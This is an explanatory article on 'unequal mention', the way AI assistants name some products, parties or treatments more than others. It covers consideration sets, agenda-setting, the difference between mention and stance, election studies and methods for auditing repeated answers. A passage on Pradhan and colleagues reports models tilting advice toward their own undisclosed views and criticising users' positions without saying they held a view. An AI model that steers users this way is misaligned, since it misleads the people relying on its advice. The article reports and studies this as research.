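# Unequal mention of options in AI advice

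## Choice sets and what it means to name an option

Unequal mention is the tendency of AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini to name some options more often than others when people ask for advice, whether about a product, a medical treatment, a provider or a party to vote for. A reply usually can't fit every option, so an assistant has to leave some out. Researchers have begun to study which ones are left out, mostly by asking assistants the same questions many times and recording the names in the answers.

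Suppose the owner of a small shop asks an assistant which accounting program to use. The owner adds that the shop has one employee, sells partly online and can spend 30 dollars a month. Twenty programs are on sale in the owner's country, and eight of them meet these needs. In the first two paragraphs of a four-paragraph reply, the assistant recommends one program and explains why it suits a small shop. In the third, it describes another suitable program without saying whether to choose it. In the last, it warns that a famous program is over the owner's budget. The assistant doesn't mention the other seventeen programs.

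The twenty programs are the owner's *choice set*, all the options open to the person who asks. The eight that meet the stated needs are the *suitable options*. A *mention* occurs when an answer names an option at least once, whether to praise it or to warn against it, so this reply contains three mentions. *Prominence* is how much space an answer gives a named option, or how early the option appears; the first program has the most. *Stance* is whether the answer favours an option, opposes it or does neither, and here each of the three programs gets a different one. A *recommendation* is advice to choose a given option, which requires both a mention and a favourable stance. The reply recommends only the first program. It leaves out six suitable programs and gives no indication that they exist.

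Żatuchin (2026), in *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?*, uses almost the same notion of a mention, counting a brand as included if an answer names it, whatever its rank and with or without an endorsement. Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, asked six models 40 times each for up to five brands of cordless drill. DeWalt, Milwaukee, Makita, Bosch and Ryobi appeared in all 240 lists, while Craftsman, a long-established brand, appeared in none. Those five brands were mentioned equally often but differed in prominence, with DeWalt consistently ranked highest and Bosch and Ryobi lower down.

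Recommendations also seem to be followed by more store visits than mentions are. Iannelli and Ai (2026), in *Straight to the Product*, linked a consumer panel's conversations with AI assistants to the same people's later visits to twenty online retailers. When an answer only mentioned a store, visits to it over the next day rose by less than one per 100 answers. The rise was 2.7 visits per 100 answers larger when the answer suggested the store for the person's need. Both researchers work for Scrunch AI, a vendor. The data are observational, so people who got a suggestion may already have been closer to buying.

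### Consideration sets

In 1969 the marketing researchers John Howard and Jagdish Sheth introduced the "evoked set", the brands that a buyer seriously considers. Later writers mostly call it the *consideration set*. On this account, buyers first use some simple rule to cut the market down to a short list, then compare the brands on it. Mere presence on the list therefore matters, because a buyer cannot choose a brand that is not there, however well it would have done in the comparison.

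The lists of brands that shoppers consider are short. In *An Evaluation Cost Model of Consideration Sets*, Hauser and Wernerfelt (1990) collected the average list lengths for several dozen kinds of product, in markets of 6 to 47 brands. Most of the averages are between two and six. One study they cite found a median of four for shampoo, at a time when shops sold more than 30.

Hauser and Wernerfelt's explanation is that considering a brand takes effort, and that each further brand adds less than the one before. Write *u* for what a brand would be worth to the buyer on a given occasion and *d* for the effort of weighing it up. A buyer who already considers *n* brands should add another only if

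E[max(u₁, …, uₙ₊₁)] − E[max(u₁, …, uₙ)] > dₙ₊₁,

that is, if the best of the longer list is expected to beat the best of the shorter one by more than the extra effort. Some invented numbers show how quickly this bites. Let each brand's worth fall anywhere between 0 and 100 points with equal chance, independently of the others. The best of two brands then averages 67 points, the best of four 80, the best of five 83 and the best of six 86. If weighing up a brand costs three points of effort, the fifth just earns its place (it adds 3.3) and the sixth does not (2.4). So a perfectly sensible buyer ignores most of the market.

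The same model also implies that a brand belongs in a buyer's consideration set because of its chance of being best on some occasion. Being good on average is neither necessary nor always enough. Retsina, a Greek wine that tastes of resin, may belong in the set even if the buyer seldom wants it, because it beats everything else with Greek food. A short list of the options that do best for people in general can therefore serve a particular person badly.

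Hauser estimated in 1978 that the first stage, the forming of a consideration set, accounted for 78 percent of the uncertainty that a model of people's choices could explain. Preferences among the considered brands accounted for the other 22 percent. It would be a mistake to apply this figure directly to assistants, because a buyer's own set already reflects what the buyer likes and can afford, so knowing the set tells you much about the choice. An assistant's list reflects the buyer only as far as the question, or other information the assistant has, describes them.

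### Agenda-setting

Media researchers reached a related idea by studying news. Work on propaganda in the 1940s had found that the media seldom changed people's political preferences. The political scientist Bernard Cohen argued that the press may often fail to tell people what to think, yet be "stunningly successful in telling their audience what to think about". This second kind of influence is called *agenda-setting*.

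Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw tested the agenda-setting hypothesis during the US presidential campaign of 1968 and published the result in 1972. They asked undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues mattered most, and compared the replies with the previous month's news. The voters' ranking of issues closely matched the media's. More than 300 studies followed, as McCombs recounts in *The Agenda-Setting Role of the Mass Media*, and most found a correlation of 0.5 or more between the media's ranking of issues and the public's.

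Such a correlation doesn't show whether editors or readers lead, since editors may cover what already worries their readers. Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982), in *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs*, raised this objection to the early studies and ran experiments to address it. They spliced old news stories into recordings of the previous evening's news and randomly assigned viewing sessions to different versions. In the first experiment, viewers who saw 18 minutes on the weakness of American defence, spread over four days, moved defence from sixth to second place among eight national problems, while its rank in the control group didn't change. A second experiment found a similar effect for defence and pollution but none for inflation, which viewers had rated at 18.5 out of 20 before they saw anything. The groups had only 13 to 15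 people each, but random assignment makes the direction of the effect much clearer than the surveys could.

McCombs points out that the items on an agenda can also be candidates, so the step from issues to options is fairly short. The effect is strongest among people who care about a subject and feel unsure about it. For newspapers, McCombs gives a correlation of 0.68 in that group, against 0.29 among people with little need for guidance. Someone who asks an assistant which accounting program to use cares about the answer and does not know it, almost by definition. A mention might therefore count for more in an assistant's reply than in a newspaper. The inflation result suggests an exception for options the person already has firmly in mind. Both ideas are extrapolated from research on political news and need to be tested directly on assistants.

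### What an assistant changes

Shops and search engines also narrow the choice set, but Malthouse and colleagues distinguish them from language models by where the candidates come from. A retailer stocks a shelf from a known catalogue, a search engine ranks existing pages, and an online shop's recommender system picks from the shop's inventory. In each case, someone could in principle list all the candidates. A language model that answers from memory has no such list and composes the short list as it writes. Malthouse and colleagues call the result a "generated set".

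The buyer thus no longer carries out the first of the two stages. Żatuchin describes the answer as a consideration set that an intermediary assembles and delivers as text. A buyer who screens brands alone has at least a rough idea of why a brand was ruled out, such as its price or a bad past experience, but the shop owner in the example doesn't know why programs are missing or that there are seventeen of them.

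The form of the answer matters as well. A page of search results shows a row of links and offers a second page to anyone who wants it. A reply in prose has no second page. The owner can of course ask for more names, and many replies end with a question that invites this, but the owner must first suspect that something is missing. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, warns in its help page *Shopping with ChatGPT Search* that ChatGPT will not necessarily show every available product. Some idea of the compression comes from Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, who put 117 real shopping questions to several systems. When they used OpenAI's interface for software developers, the search step returned 37 web pages per question on average and the finished answer cited about three. (Which of the 37 shaped the answer is unknown.)

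Prose answers also mix listing options with recommending them. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that, among answers that named a product, 79 percent of ChatGPT's stated a first-person preference, such as "my pick would be", compared with 7 percent of Gemini's and 2 percent of those from AI Overviews, the summaries Google shows with its search results. ChatGPT also called some product "best" in 73 percent of answers, compared with 43 percent for Gemini and 48 percent for AI Overviews. Two assistants could therefore name the same phones and still give a reader quite different impressions of how settled the choice is.

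Listing the best option does not guarantee that the consumer will choose it. In the theoretical model in *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026), an assistant always includes the product that would suit the consumer best, together with one other, and comparing the two can lead the consumer to choose the worse one.

However, an assistant's list is less closed than the set of options a buyer has in mind. Iannelli and Ai found that after answers that named a specific product at a store, shoppers' views of other products there also rose, from 1.4 per 100 answers to at least 2.6. An unnamed option still has some chance if the person later sees the alternatives, as on a shop's website or a ballot paper. It has less chance where the alternatives aren't displayed, and a patient choosing between treatments may never see them listed.

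### How a model comes to name an option

A language model writes its answer a small piece at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next piece, based on patterns learned from text, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists the company's sources as the public internet, material from partner organisations, and information that users, trainers and researchers supply. If people have often written about a certain accounting program in connection with small shops, the model becomes more likely to name it when someone asks about small shops. It can do so without having compared that program with any others.

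Many assistants can also search the web before they answer. The model can then use the retrieved pages to name options that its training text barely covered. What it learned in training still influences the answer. OpenAI says that one factor in ChatGPT's product results is the response the model generates before it considers any new search results.

The last influence is tuning. After the main training, developers adjust the model towards answers that people like, using examples that people have written and comparisons in which people pick the better of several answers. OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT?* calls this by its usual name, reinforcement learning with human feedback. Żatuchin expects tuning to favour replies that name several plausible options, because people tend to prefer answers that look complete and even-handed. That would work against the model's tendency to name the most familiar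 options. The study did not measure the two effects separately, so their relative strength is unknown.

Because of the random draws, the same question can bring different names a minute later. One answer may contain five brands and the next fifteen, according to *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a proposal for auditing by repeated questions. Some variation remains even when the user sets the randomness to zero. In late 2025 Rand Fishkin of the company SparkToro and Patrick O'Donnell of the start-up Gumshoe.ai had volunteers run prompts 2,961 times on ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI search. The chance that ChatGPT or Google's AI search would return the same list of brands twice was below one in a hundred, according to Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query*. Two lists count as different if a single name changes, so this figure makes the answers seem more chaotic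 than they are.

A fairer measure is overlap, the number of names that two answers share divided by the number of different names across both. Two lists of five brands with three in common score 3/7, or 0.43. In *Don't Measure Once*, Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026) put Swiss shopping questions to four AI search systems up to ten times each and compared answers given within 24 hours of one another. The average overlap ran from 0.33 for sports goods to 0.48 for consumer electronics. Answers they had collected earlier on consecutive days overlapped at least as much, so most of the variation probably comes from how the systems produce answers rather than from changes on the web. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues compared exact products rather than brands and measured an overlap of only 0.18 for ChatGPT, though this is a lower bound because they counted "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as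 two products.

Some names appear much more consistently than these averages suggest, as the five drill brands show. Distinguishing them from names that appear by chance requires many answers to the same question. An option's *mention rate* is the proportion of those answers that name it. An accounting program with a mention rate of 30 percent is missing from most answers, and someone who asks only once and doesn't see it can't distinguish it from a brand like Craftsman, which was never named in 240 answers.

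## How unequal mention differs from stance

People who worry about political bias in AI assistants usually worry about stance, but an assistant can also disadvantage a party without criticizing it. It may describe every party it names fairly and still omit the same small party from nine answers in ten.

Unequal mention and partiality are distinct biases if either can change while the other stays fixed. Otherwise, "unequal mention" would be another name for partiality, and measuring an assistant's opinions would show which options it leaves out.

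In a hypothetical election, four parties, Oak, Elm, Birch and Pine, have all published plans to help with high rents. A voter asks an assistant what the parties would do about rents. Here are four answers it could give.

| | Neutral stance | Partial stance |
|---|---|---|
| Equal mention | Oak would cap rents, Elm would build more homes, Birch would tax empty flats and Pine would subsidise tenants. | Oak would cap rents, which would help at once. Elm's homes would come too late, Birch's tax would raise little, and Pine's subsidy would end up with landlords. |
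| Unequal mention | Oak would cap rents and Elm would build more homes. | Oak would cap rents, which would help at once. Elm's homes would come too late. |

Going down either column removes Birch and Pine and leaves what the answer says about Oak and Elm as it was. Going across either row adds verdicts and leaves the names alone. So each bias can change without the other. (Each cell should be read as the answer the assistant typically gives.)

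Counts of recommendations can hide unequal mention. The share of answers that recommend an option equals the share that mention it multiplied by the share of those mentions that recommend it. Suppose an assistant names the Oak party in every answer and recommends it in one answer out of five, but names the Pine party in only one answer out of five and recommends it each time. The assistant recommends each party in 20 percent of answers, but a voter who asks once is certain to hear of Oak and has only a 20 percent chance of hearing of Pine.

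If an assistant never names an option, readers cannot judge its stance on that option from its answers. Stance and mention can therefore be fully separated only for options the assistant mentions at least sometimes.

### Three hard cases

Suppose an answer names only Birch, and only to call its tax on empty flats a failure. Birch then gets all the mentions, but the answer's stance is against it. The two biases point in opposite directions, so they can hardly be the same thing. Offsetting one against the other in a single score would be a mistake, because whether a hostile mention helps or harms Birch depends on how voters react to it.

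A harder case is an assistant that leaves Pine out because it disapproves of subsidies, since this omission does express an opinion. But its answer may be identical to the one in the lower left cell of the table, which an assistant could also give because Pine is little known. A patient whose doctor doesn't mention a treatment likewise can't tell whether the doctor distrusts it or has never heard of it. Someone who has only the answers should record an omission and no stance, and use another kind of test to find the cause.

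The last case is a bare list that readers take as an endorsement. If the voter asks which parties are standing, "Oak and Elm" is an incomplete statement of fact. If the voter asks which parties have a good plan for rents, the same answer means that these two do. Stance therefore depends on the question and answer together. The assistant could still change the stance while keeping the names, by adding that other parties have plans too and that it isn't ranking any of them.

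The distinction between mention and stance is somewhat weaker in advice, because a bare mention is favourable by default and a neutral one needs extra words. Still, readers may not treat every mention as advice. In Iannelli and Ai's shopping data, visits to a store rose much less after a bare mention than after a suggestion. It is also practical to code mention and stance separately, and one audit of mental-health answers records a stance for each treatment named.

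### How media researchers and AI companies divide up bias

Media researchers made a similar distinction long before ChatGPT. In *Media bias in presidential elections*, D'Alessio and Allen (2000) pooled 59 quantitative studies of US presidential campaigns since 1948 and considered three kinds of partisan bias. *Gatekeeping bias* is a preference for selecting stories from one party, *coverage bias* is giving one party more coverage, and *statement bias* is covering one party more favourably. D'Alessio and Allen found no significant bias in newspapers as a whole and virtually none in newsmagazines. Television network news had small coverage and statement biases that probably didn't matter.

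Statement bias corresponds to stance, and coverage bias is close to prominence. Gatekeeping bias is the closest to unequal mention, since it concerns what gets in at all, but the match is loose because assistants select options rather than stories. A newspaper can hardly report on an American presidential campaign without naming both main parties, but complete absence is much more likely with ten parties or twenty accounting programs. Absence is easier to measure in an assistant's answers about an election than in news coverage, because the ballot paper lists every party the assistant could have named, while nobody has a full list of the stories that editors turned down.

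OpenAI's own test of political bias, described in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), divides the subject differently, into five kinds. A model may dismiss the user's viewpoint, amplify the user's political slant, present political opinions as its own, or refuse a political question without a valid reason. The fifth kind, *asymmetric coverage*, seems very similar to unequal mention. OpenAI defines it as answers that "selectively emphasize one perspective or omit others" where several legitimate viewpoints exist and the user hasn't asked for just one side.

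This definition covers the omission of perspectives, but not of parties. In the rent example, an answer could cover every perspective without naming any party if it explained the cases for caps, building, taxes and subsidies. If Birch largely agreed with Oak, and Pine with Elm, an answer could also cover both camps by naming only Oak and Elm. A grader looking for missing perspectives would find none, even though the answer left out half the parties.

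The way OpenAI scores answers matters too. It wrote about 500 prompts, on 100 topics with five political slants each, and had a GPT-5 model score each answer from 0 to 1. A grader who sees one answer that names two of four parties may reasonably accept it, because answers have to stop somewhere. Only a count over many answers would show that the same two parties appear every time. OpenAI also excluded behaviour that depends on web search. When bias did appear, asymmetric coverage was among the three most common forms, along with personal opinions and emotional escalation. But OpenAI's estimate that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's answers in real use show signs of political bias is no guide to mention rates. (It is a proportion of all answers, and OpenAI itself puts the low figure down partly to how seldom people ask politically slanted questions.)

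In November 2025, Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, published a test of even-handedness. According to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025), the test measures how well a model engages with opposing perspectives and how often it refuses to answer. Anthropic acknowledged that people don't agree on what political bias is or how to measure it. The prompts come in pairs. In an example from eWeek's *Anthropic*, one prompt asks for an argument that the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law, strengthens healthcare, and the other asks for the opposite argument. The responses would count as uneven if one side got three solid paragraphs and the other got a few bullet points.

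Graders can disagree about whether a model treats two sides evenly. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check on 250 prompts in which GPT-5 replaced Claude as the grader. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers even though only one noted that the issue was complex, or one made a visibly stronger case for its side. Claude marked such pairs as uneven. Both graders compared how well a model treated two sides that the prompts had supplied, so the model never had to decide which sides to bring up. An assistant that told every voter about Oak and Elm but never mentioned Pine could therefore get a perfect score.

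### What election studies have measured

Many assistants now avoid recommending a party, so elections are a good place to see what remains when explicit advice is rare. Catalan News' *AI chatbots avoid recommending a party ahead of Spanish general election* (2026) reports a study by Ferran Lalueza and Cristina Aced of the Open University of Catalonia (UOC) and Víctor Gil of Science4Insights. Before Spain's election of November 29, 2026, they put 61 questions, such as which party handles immigration best, to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Claude and Google's AI Mode and AI Overviews. They asked each question in Spanish, Catalan, Galician and Basque, for a total of 1,464 queries. Only 10.2 percent of the answers recommended a party directly. Another 7.7 percent came close, offering a range of options ranked by the user's priorities. The remaining 82.2 percent made no recommendation.

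The 149 answers that did pick a party contained 280 recommendations, because one answer could pick several. The Socialists (PSOE) received 23.6 percent of these, the left-wing alliance Sumar 16.1 percent, the conservative People's Party (PP) 15.7 percent, the far-right Vox 10.4 percent and the left-wing Podemos 7.5 percent. Roughly a quarter went to other parties.

These shares are easy to overinterpret. The Socialists' 23.6 percent comes to 66 recommendations, so fewer than 5 percent of all answers recommended them. The shares also mostly reflect two assistants. Grok recommended a party in 40.6 percent of its 244 answers and ChatGPT in 14.3 percent, together making up about 134 of the 149 answers that recommended a party. Claude and Gemini did so in under 1 percent. The order of the parties may not be stable. Lalueza said that the PP and Vox had gained ground since the team's first round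 in January, and Carbonell (2026) reported in *La IA vira cap a la dreta* on November 24 that assistants leaned towards the PP when they recommended a party.

About 1,200 answers, 82.2 percent of the total, made no recommendation. They include answers that describe parties without favouring any, answers that name no party, and refusals. The percentage would be the same whether every neutral description covered only the Socialists, the PP and Vox or covered ten parties, so a high rate of abstention is compatible with very unequal mention. Gil makes a related point in Libertad Digital's *El peligroso sesgo de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2026), arguing that even when an assistant replies that no party handles an issue better than the others, it ends up giving information that points the user towards one of them.

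The January round did count mentions separately from recommendations. UOC's *Can AI decide how I vote?* describes 1,220 queries to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity, all explicitly asking for a recommendation. ChatGPT and Gemini both named about five parties per answer on average, but ChatGPT recommended a party in 43.2 percent of its answers, while Gemini declined to recommend one in more than 90 percent. Copilot and Perplexity declined about as often as Gemini but named only two or three parties. Gemini therefore resembled ChatGPT in mention but not in stance, and differed from Copilot and Perplexity mainly in mention. This is close to a real example of the pattern in the table above, although the averages don't show which parties the assistants named, and declining to recommend a party is not quite the same as being neutral.

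Mention and recommendation also differed for individual parties. Vox appeared often, but its recommendations always stayed below 6 percent. The PP had a mention figure of 96.3 percent but a recommendation score of only 28.2, far behind the Socialists. UOC doesn't explain the unit of the score, so subtracting one number from the other would be meaningless. The Socialists were the most recommended party in all four languages, but mentions varied with the language of the question. Answers named an average of 4.78 parties in Catalan and 3.82 in Spanish, and the Catalan parties ERC and Junts came up more often in Catalan.

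Counting explicit recommendations can also miss most of an answer's stance. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a preliminary report from Princeton University, covers 160 American ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. In the last days before the November 2026 midterm elections, a browser extension sent questions through the participants' own accounts, asking each question twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. Some questions asked for voting advice, such as whom to support in the Texas Senate race if the cost of living matters most.

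Two other AI models identified an outright endorsement in 2 of 576 voting-advice answers. They also rated every answer on a seven-point scale, from favouring the Democratic side to favouring the Republican side. With memory on, answers moved towards the participant's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, or about a tenth of a point. The researchers found no substantial differences in sources or tone, so they attribute the differences in slant to what the answers emphasise.

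This kind of slant doesn't require leaving anyone out. In a race with two main candidates, an answer can mention both about equally and still use its best arguments on one. That would be a difference in stance, perhaps helped by prominence. A scale that runs from Democratic to Republican can't measure whether minor-party candidates are left out, so an answer that ignored them could still score a neutral zero.

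### Do a model's opinions predict its advice?

If a model's political opinions alone explained its unequal treatment of parties, measuring those opinions should reveal which parties benefit. In February and March 2026, a Danish team led by Stephanie Brandl measured both the models' opinions and which parties benefited. According to a summary in the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers*, the team first had several models, including those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, take positions on statements from Danish candidate tests, which are questionnaires that match voters with politicians. All the models came out at the centre or to the left of it, near two parties, the Social Democrats and The Alternative.

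In another experiment, the team created fictitious voters from real candidates' answers to the questionnaire and asked models to recommend parties to them. The models recommended the Red–Green Alliance, the Moderates and Liberal Alliance disproportionately often. Some models never suggested the Conservative People's Party, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats as a first choice.

The favoured parties are not the ones closest to the models' own positions. They don't share a political direction either, since the Red–Green Alliance is on the left and Liberal Alliance is on the right. So something other than agreement seems to affect the advice. An election experiment in Japan supports this, because models recommended parties unequally even when the parties held the same positions. However, the Danish result covers only first choices. A model that never put Venstre first may still have named it second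 or third, so the study is clearer evidence that recommendations differ from opinions than that mentions do.

The most serious challenge to the distinction is that a model's opinions may shape what its answer contains. If models omitted options mostly because of negative opinions of them, as in the case of Pine and its subsidies, unequal mention would largely be a form of stance. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, provide the best evidence for taking this possibility seriously. They put 220 contested questions, each with two opposing answers, to six models. The subjects ranged from public policy and moral dilemmas to etiquette and software. They first had each model pick a side several times to establish its position. Then, in fresh conversations, they asked it to argue for a given side or to help a user who already leaned one way.

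Two judge models scored each reply from −4 to +4, and the researchers set the sign so that positive scores favour the model's own side. Call the score *a* when the user leans towards the model's side and *b* when the user leans the other way. The influence of the model's own position is then the average of the two, and the influence of the user's request is half the difference:

own influence = (a + b) / 2, request influence = (a − b) / 2.

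A model that only follows the user scores +4 and −4, so its own influence is 0 and the request influence is 4. If the scores are +3 and +1, own influence is 2 and request influence is 1, so the reply favours the model's side whichever way the user leans.

When asked to argue for a side, all six models followed the request almost completely (average request influence was 3.87) and showed almost no trace of their own position. Anthropic's paired prompts set much the same task. The models' positions began to show when a user wanted help thinking through a question. Replies criticised the user's view one-sidedly in 46 percent of cases when the model held the opposite view, and in 16 percent when it shared the user's view. In 85 percent of the critical replies, the model didn't disclose that it had a view.

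Pradhan and colleagues also tested whether the opinion causes the tilt. In three models whose internal workings can be inspected, they found a pattern of activity that distinguishes agreement with the user from disagreement, and pushed against it. The tilt reversed in two of them. In one of these, Qwen, replies went from an average of 1.29 points in favour of the model's own side to 1.76 points against it. A random push of the same strength didn't have this effect.

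This is strong evidence that an undisclosed opinion can determine what an answer emphasizes, but weaker evidence about what it omits. Each question had only two sides and the user had already stated one, so the models had little opportunity to leave an option out. The experiment comes close to holding mention fixed while stance varies, which supports one half of the claim that the two are separable.

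But a model that plays down an option when comparing two, giving it only one unenthusiastic sentence, may well leave it out when there are twenty options and room for five. Pradhan and colleagues also cite work by Betley and colleagues in which a model's values shaped the information it supplied, and the model did not disclose those values.

Unequal mention and stance are different properties of an answer, but they don't necessarily have separate causes. Researchers can count mentions without knowing what the model thinks, and a voter who never hears of Pine is no better informed if the omission had an innocent reason. A model's opinion is probably one reason it omits options, but researchers can't tell from the answers alone how large a part opinion plays. For example, two of the six models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer, both gave no verdict in about 88 percent of their replies on public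 policy. When forced to choose, Muse took a strong position on 73 percent of the same questions and Sonnet on 4 percent.

The methods of Pradhan and colleagues could be extended to test whether a model leaves options out because it disfavours them. Researchers would first force the model to choose between many pairs of options, to learn which ones it disfavours, including any that it never names unprompted. They would then ask for advice many times and compare how often the model mentions favoured and disfavoured options that are equally well known and suit the user equally well. Finally, they would intervene inside the model to counteract its disapproval and see whether it began to mention the omitted options. If it didn't, removing the model's political opinions would not lead it to mention Pine to voters.

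## Counting mentions across repeated answers

The count of how many answers name each option depends on a series of small decisions by the auditor. In one study of consulting firms, EY fell from first to sixth after the author corrected how the software searched for the firm's name.

### Writing the prompts

The prompts should name none of the options, since an answer is likely to repeat any name in the question. Answers to "Is party A better than party B on rents?" show little about whether an assistant would have brought up either party unasked. In *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?*, Żatuchin put 250 questions to three systems and counted how often they named 50 brands. The first version of the paper described the questions as free of brand names, but 55 of them named at least one of the 50 brands.

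Rewording a prompt changes the recommended brands more than repeating it word for word does. *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (Jack, Lehman and colleagues, 2026) compared lists of recommended brands from OpenAI and Anthropic models with web search. When a prompt was repeated word for word, two lists overlapped by 0.50 to 0.61 on average, depending on the model. When it was merely reworded, for example from "best CRM" to "top CRM" (a CRM is a program for managing customers), the overlap was 0.29. For two lists of ten brands, that means about seven shared names when the prompt is repeated and four or five when it is reworded. The two figures come from different sets of prompts, so the size of the gap is approximate. Adding a requirement, such as a country or a company size, lowered the overlap to 0.135, but a good answer should change when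 the customer's needs do.

All four researchers work for a vendor, Unusual, and they argue against tracking tools that other companies sell. Still, an audit with one wording per question partly measures the wording, so it should use several wordings and average the results, which takes little effort.

The choice of questions can introduce error too. Researchers who invent their own may ask things that no customer would. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues took theirs from logs of real conversations with AI models, but the people in those logs were unusually interested in technology. The team also removed very specific questions, which are probably the ones a little-known product is most likely to suit. Schulte and colleagues built prompts from the questions Google suggests to searchers, but some of these, such as what the 80 percent rule in running is, hardly call for a brand.

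Instructions about format also affect the count. Malthouse and colleagues asked for up to five brands in a machine-readable format, which makes the names easy to extract. But with a limit of five, a brand that would usually have come sixth gets a mention rate close to zero.

### Repeating them

One answer shows an assistant's regular names plus a changing selection of others. Mike Sonders put 12 questions about business software to the free version of ChatGPT 100 times each, as reported in Search Engine Land's *What repeated ChatGPT runs reveal about brand visibility*. An answer named about ten brands on average, but the 100 answers to a question together named about 44. Only about five of those appeared in at least 80 answers. In crowded markets such as accounting software, 72 percent of the brands appeared in fewer than 20. (Sonders founded a company that sells a tracking tool.)

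The number of repeats needed depends on what the auditor wants to know, and showing that an assistant never names an option takes many. If an option's true mention rate is *r*, the chance that it is missing from all *n* independent answers is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. An option with a 10 percent rate has a 35 percent chance of being missing from all of ten answers, and it takes 29 answers to bring that chance below 5 percent.

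Żatuchin (2026), in *Measuring Brand and Source Discovery under Repeated LLM Queries*, put 50 buying questions to six models 15 times each. Ten answers typically contained 93 to 95 percent of the brands found across all 15. For most questions, at least one brand appeared in only one of the 15 answers, so further repeats would probably have produced more brands. The percentages are therefore shares of the brands found in 15 answers, not of all the brands a model could name.

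Estimating one option's mention rate also takes many repeats. Jack and colleagues calculate that with 30 repeats, a rate near 50 percent has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. By the usual formula, 100 repeats reduce the margin to about 10 points. Schulte and colleagues advise at least seven repeats per prompt per day, which is enough to distinguish a brand that is nearly always mentioned from one that almost never is, but not much more.

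Averages over many questions need far fewer repeats. *The Dice Roll Method* reports a reliability score from 0 to 1, the proportion of the variation in averages that reflects real differences between questions. For the number of brands per answer across 250 questions, five repeats gave 0.96. For five versions of a single question about gifts, five repeats gave only 0.27, and the interval around it ran from 0 to 0.52. An earlier version of the paper recommended fixed numbers of repeats, but Żatuchin, its author, withdrew them because the figures behind them came from a synthetic data generator. The current advice is to run a pilot first and then use

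repeats = 4 × (variance between repeats) / (variance between prompts),

which brings the reliability to 0.80. If repeats of a prompt vary twice as much as prompts differ from one another, the auditor needs eight.

Each repeat should start a new conversation, or earlier answers will influence later ones. The repeats should also be close together in time because, as *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) points out, companies often update models without announcing it. Too few repeats are especially misleading when an audit compares assistants. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that two ChatGPT answers to the same question shared about as few products as a ChatGPT answer and a Google AI Overview did. With only one answer from each, chance variation would look like a difference between the two companies.

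### Programming interface or consumer product

Most audits send prompts through the AI company's API, an interface for software, instead of the app or website that consumers use. This is faster and gives the auditor more control. But the consumer product adds hidden instructions, filters and often a different search system, so its answers can differ even when the model has the same name.

Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical test questions to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the API and the chatbot interface. Through the API, accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher on average, and repeated answers agreed slightly more often. The researchers tried to imitate the consumer products by adding publicly circulated copies of their hidden instructions and changing the settings for randomness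 and reasoning, but this didn't reliably close the gap. They could match the models across the two routes only approximately, and test scores don't measure which options an answer names.

Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) came closer to counting mentions in *Challenges of Auditing*. They put 50 patients' health questions to ChatGPT and to the API three times each and recorded the diagnoses, tests and other clinical concepts that the answers added. With GPT-5.3, ChatGPT added 6.7 concepts on average and the API added 5.9. With GPT-5.4, ChatGPT added 6.7 and the API added 7.4. For GPT-5.3, the overlap between a ChatGPT answer and an API answer was 0.615, compared with 0.653 between two answers from the same source. Using ChatGPT rather than the API therefore made a real but small difference to what the answers named, and which of the two named more depended on the model.

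Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that ChatGPT's website and API shared 12 percent of the sites they cited for the same shopping question, and in 61 percent of pairs they shared none. Two answers from the website shared 26 percent, so run-to-run variation explains only part of the difference. The team didn't compare the products that the website and API named. An API audit is probably a better guide to the consumer product when search is off than when it is on. Even an audit of the website usually relies on new or logged-out sessions, which can't show the answers users get when the assistant draws on their history.

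### Turning answers into counts

The simplest way to find names is to search each answer for the strings on a fixed list. This method put EY in first place because Żatuchin's original software found "ey" in 2,912 answers, though in many of them the letters appeared only inside words such as "they", "key" and "journey". The corrected software looks for whole words and requires capitals where a name is also an ordinary word. It found EY in 437 answers, and the correction removed about a quarter of all recorded mentions.

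A fixed list also misses every option that isn't on it. The alternative is to collect all the capitalised strings and have a language model decide which are relevant names. In the audit of 50 buying questions, Żatuchin first discarded single words that occurred only once. This removed GoHighLevel, which one answer had named in a comparison of CRM programs. When a language model reassessed all 45,683 candidate strings, the set of names changed in half of the 4,500 answers. The proportion of names that ten repeats recovered changed by less than five percentage points for every model, so some summary figures can stay nearly the same despite many errors in individual answers. But a filter that drops rare names is unsuitable for an audit meant to find out which rare names appear.

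Jack and colleagues had two language models extract the brands and counted only those that both found. This protects against invented mentions but misses some real ones. It may miss many, because the two models' lists overlapped by only 0.62 to 0.69.

Anyone counting mentions must next decide which names refer to the same option. Merging too few names splits an option's mentions among several spellings, while merging too many gives it another option's mentions. In Żatuchin's 50-brand study, 12 of the 27 mentions counted for Bolt Market, a grocery service, actually referred to its sister app Bolt Food. How much to merge depends on what the person can choose. If several parties run as one alliance, the alliance is a single option for a voter. Amazon's online shop and its cloud service AWS are separate options, since hardly anyone chooses between them.

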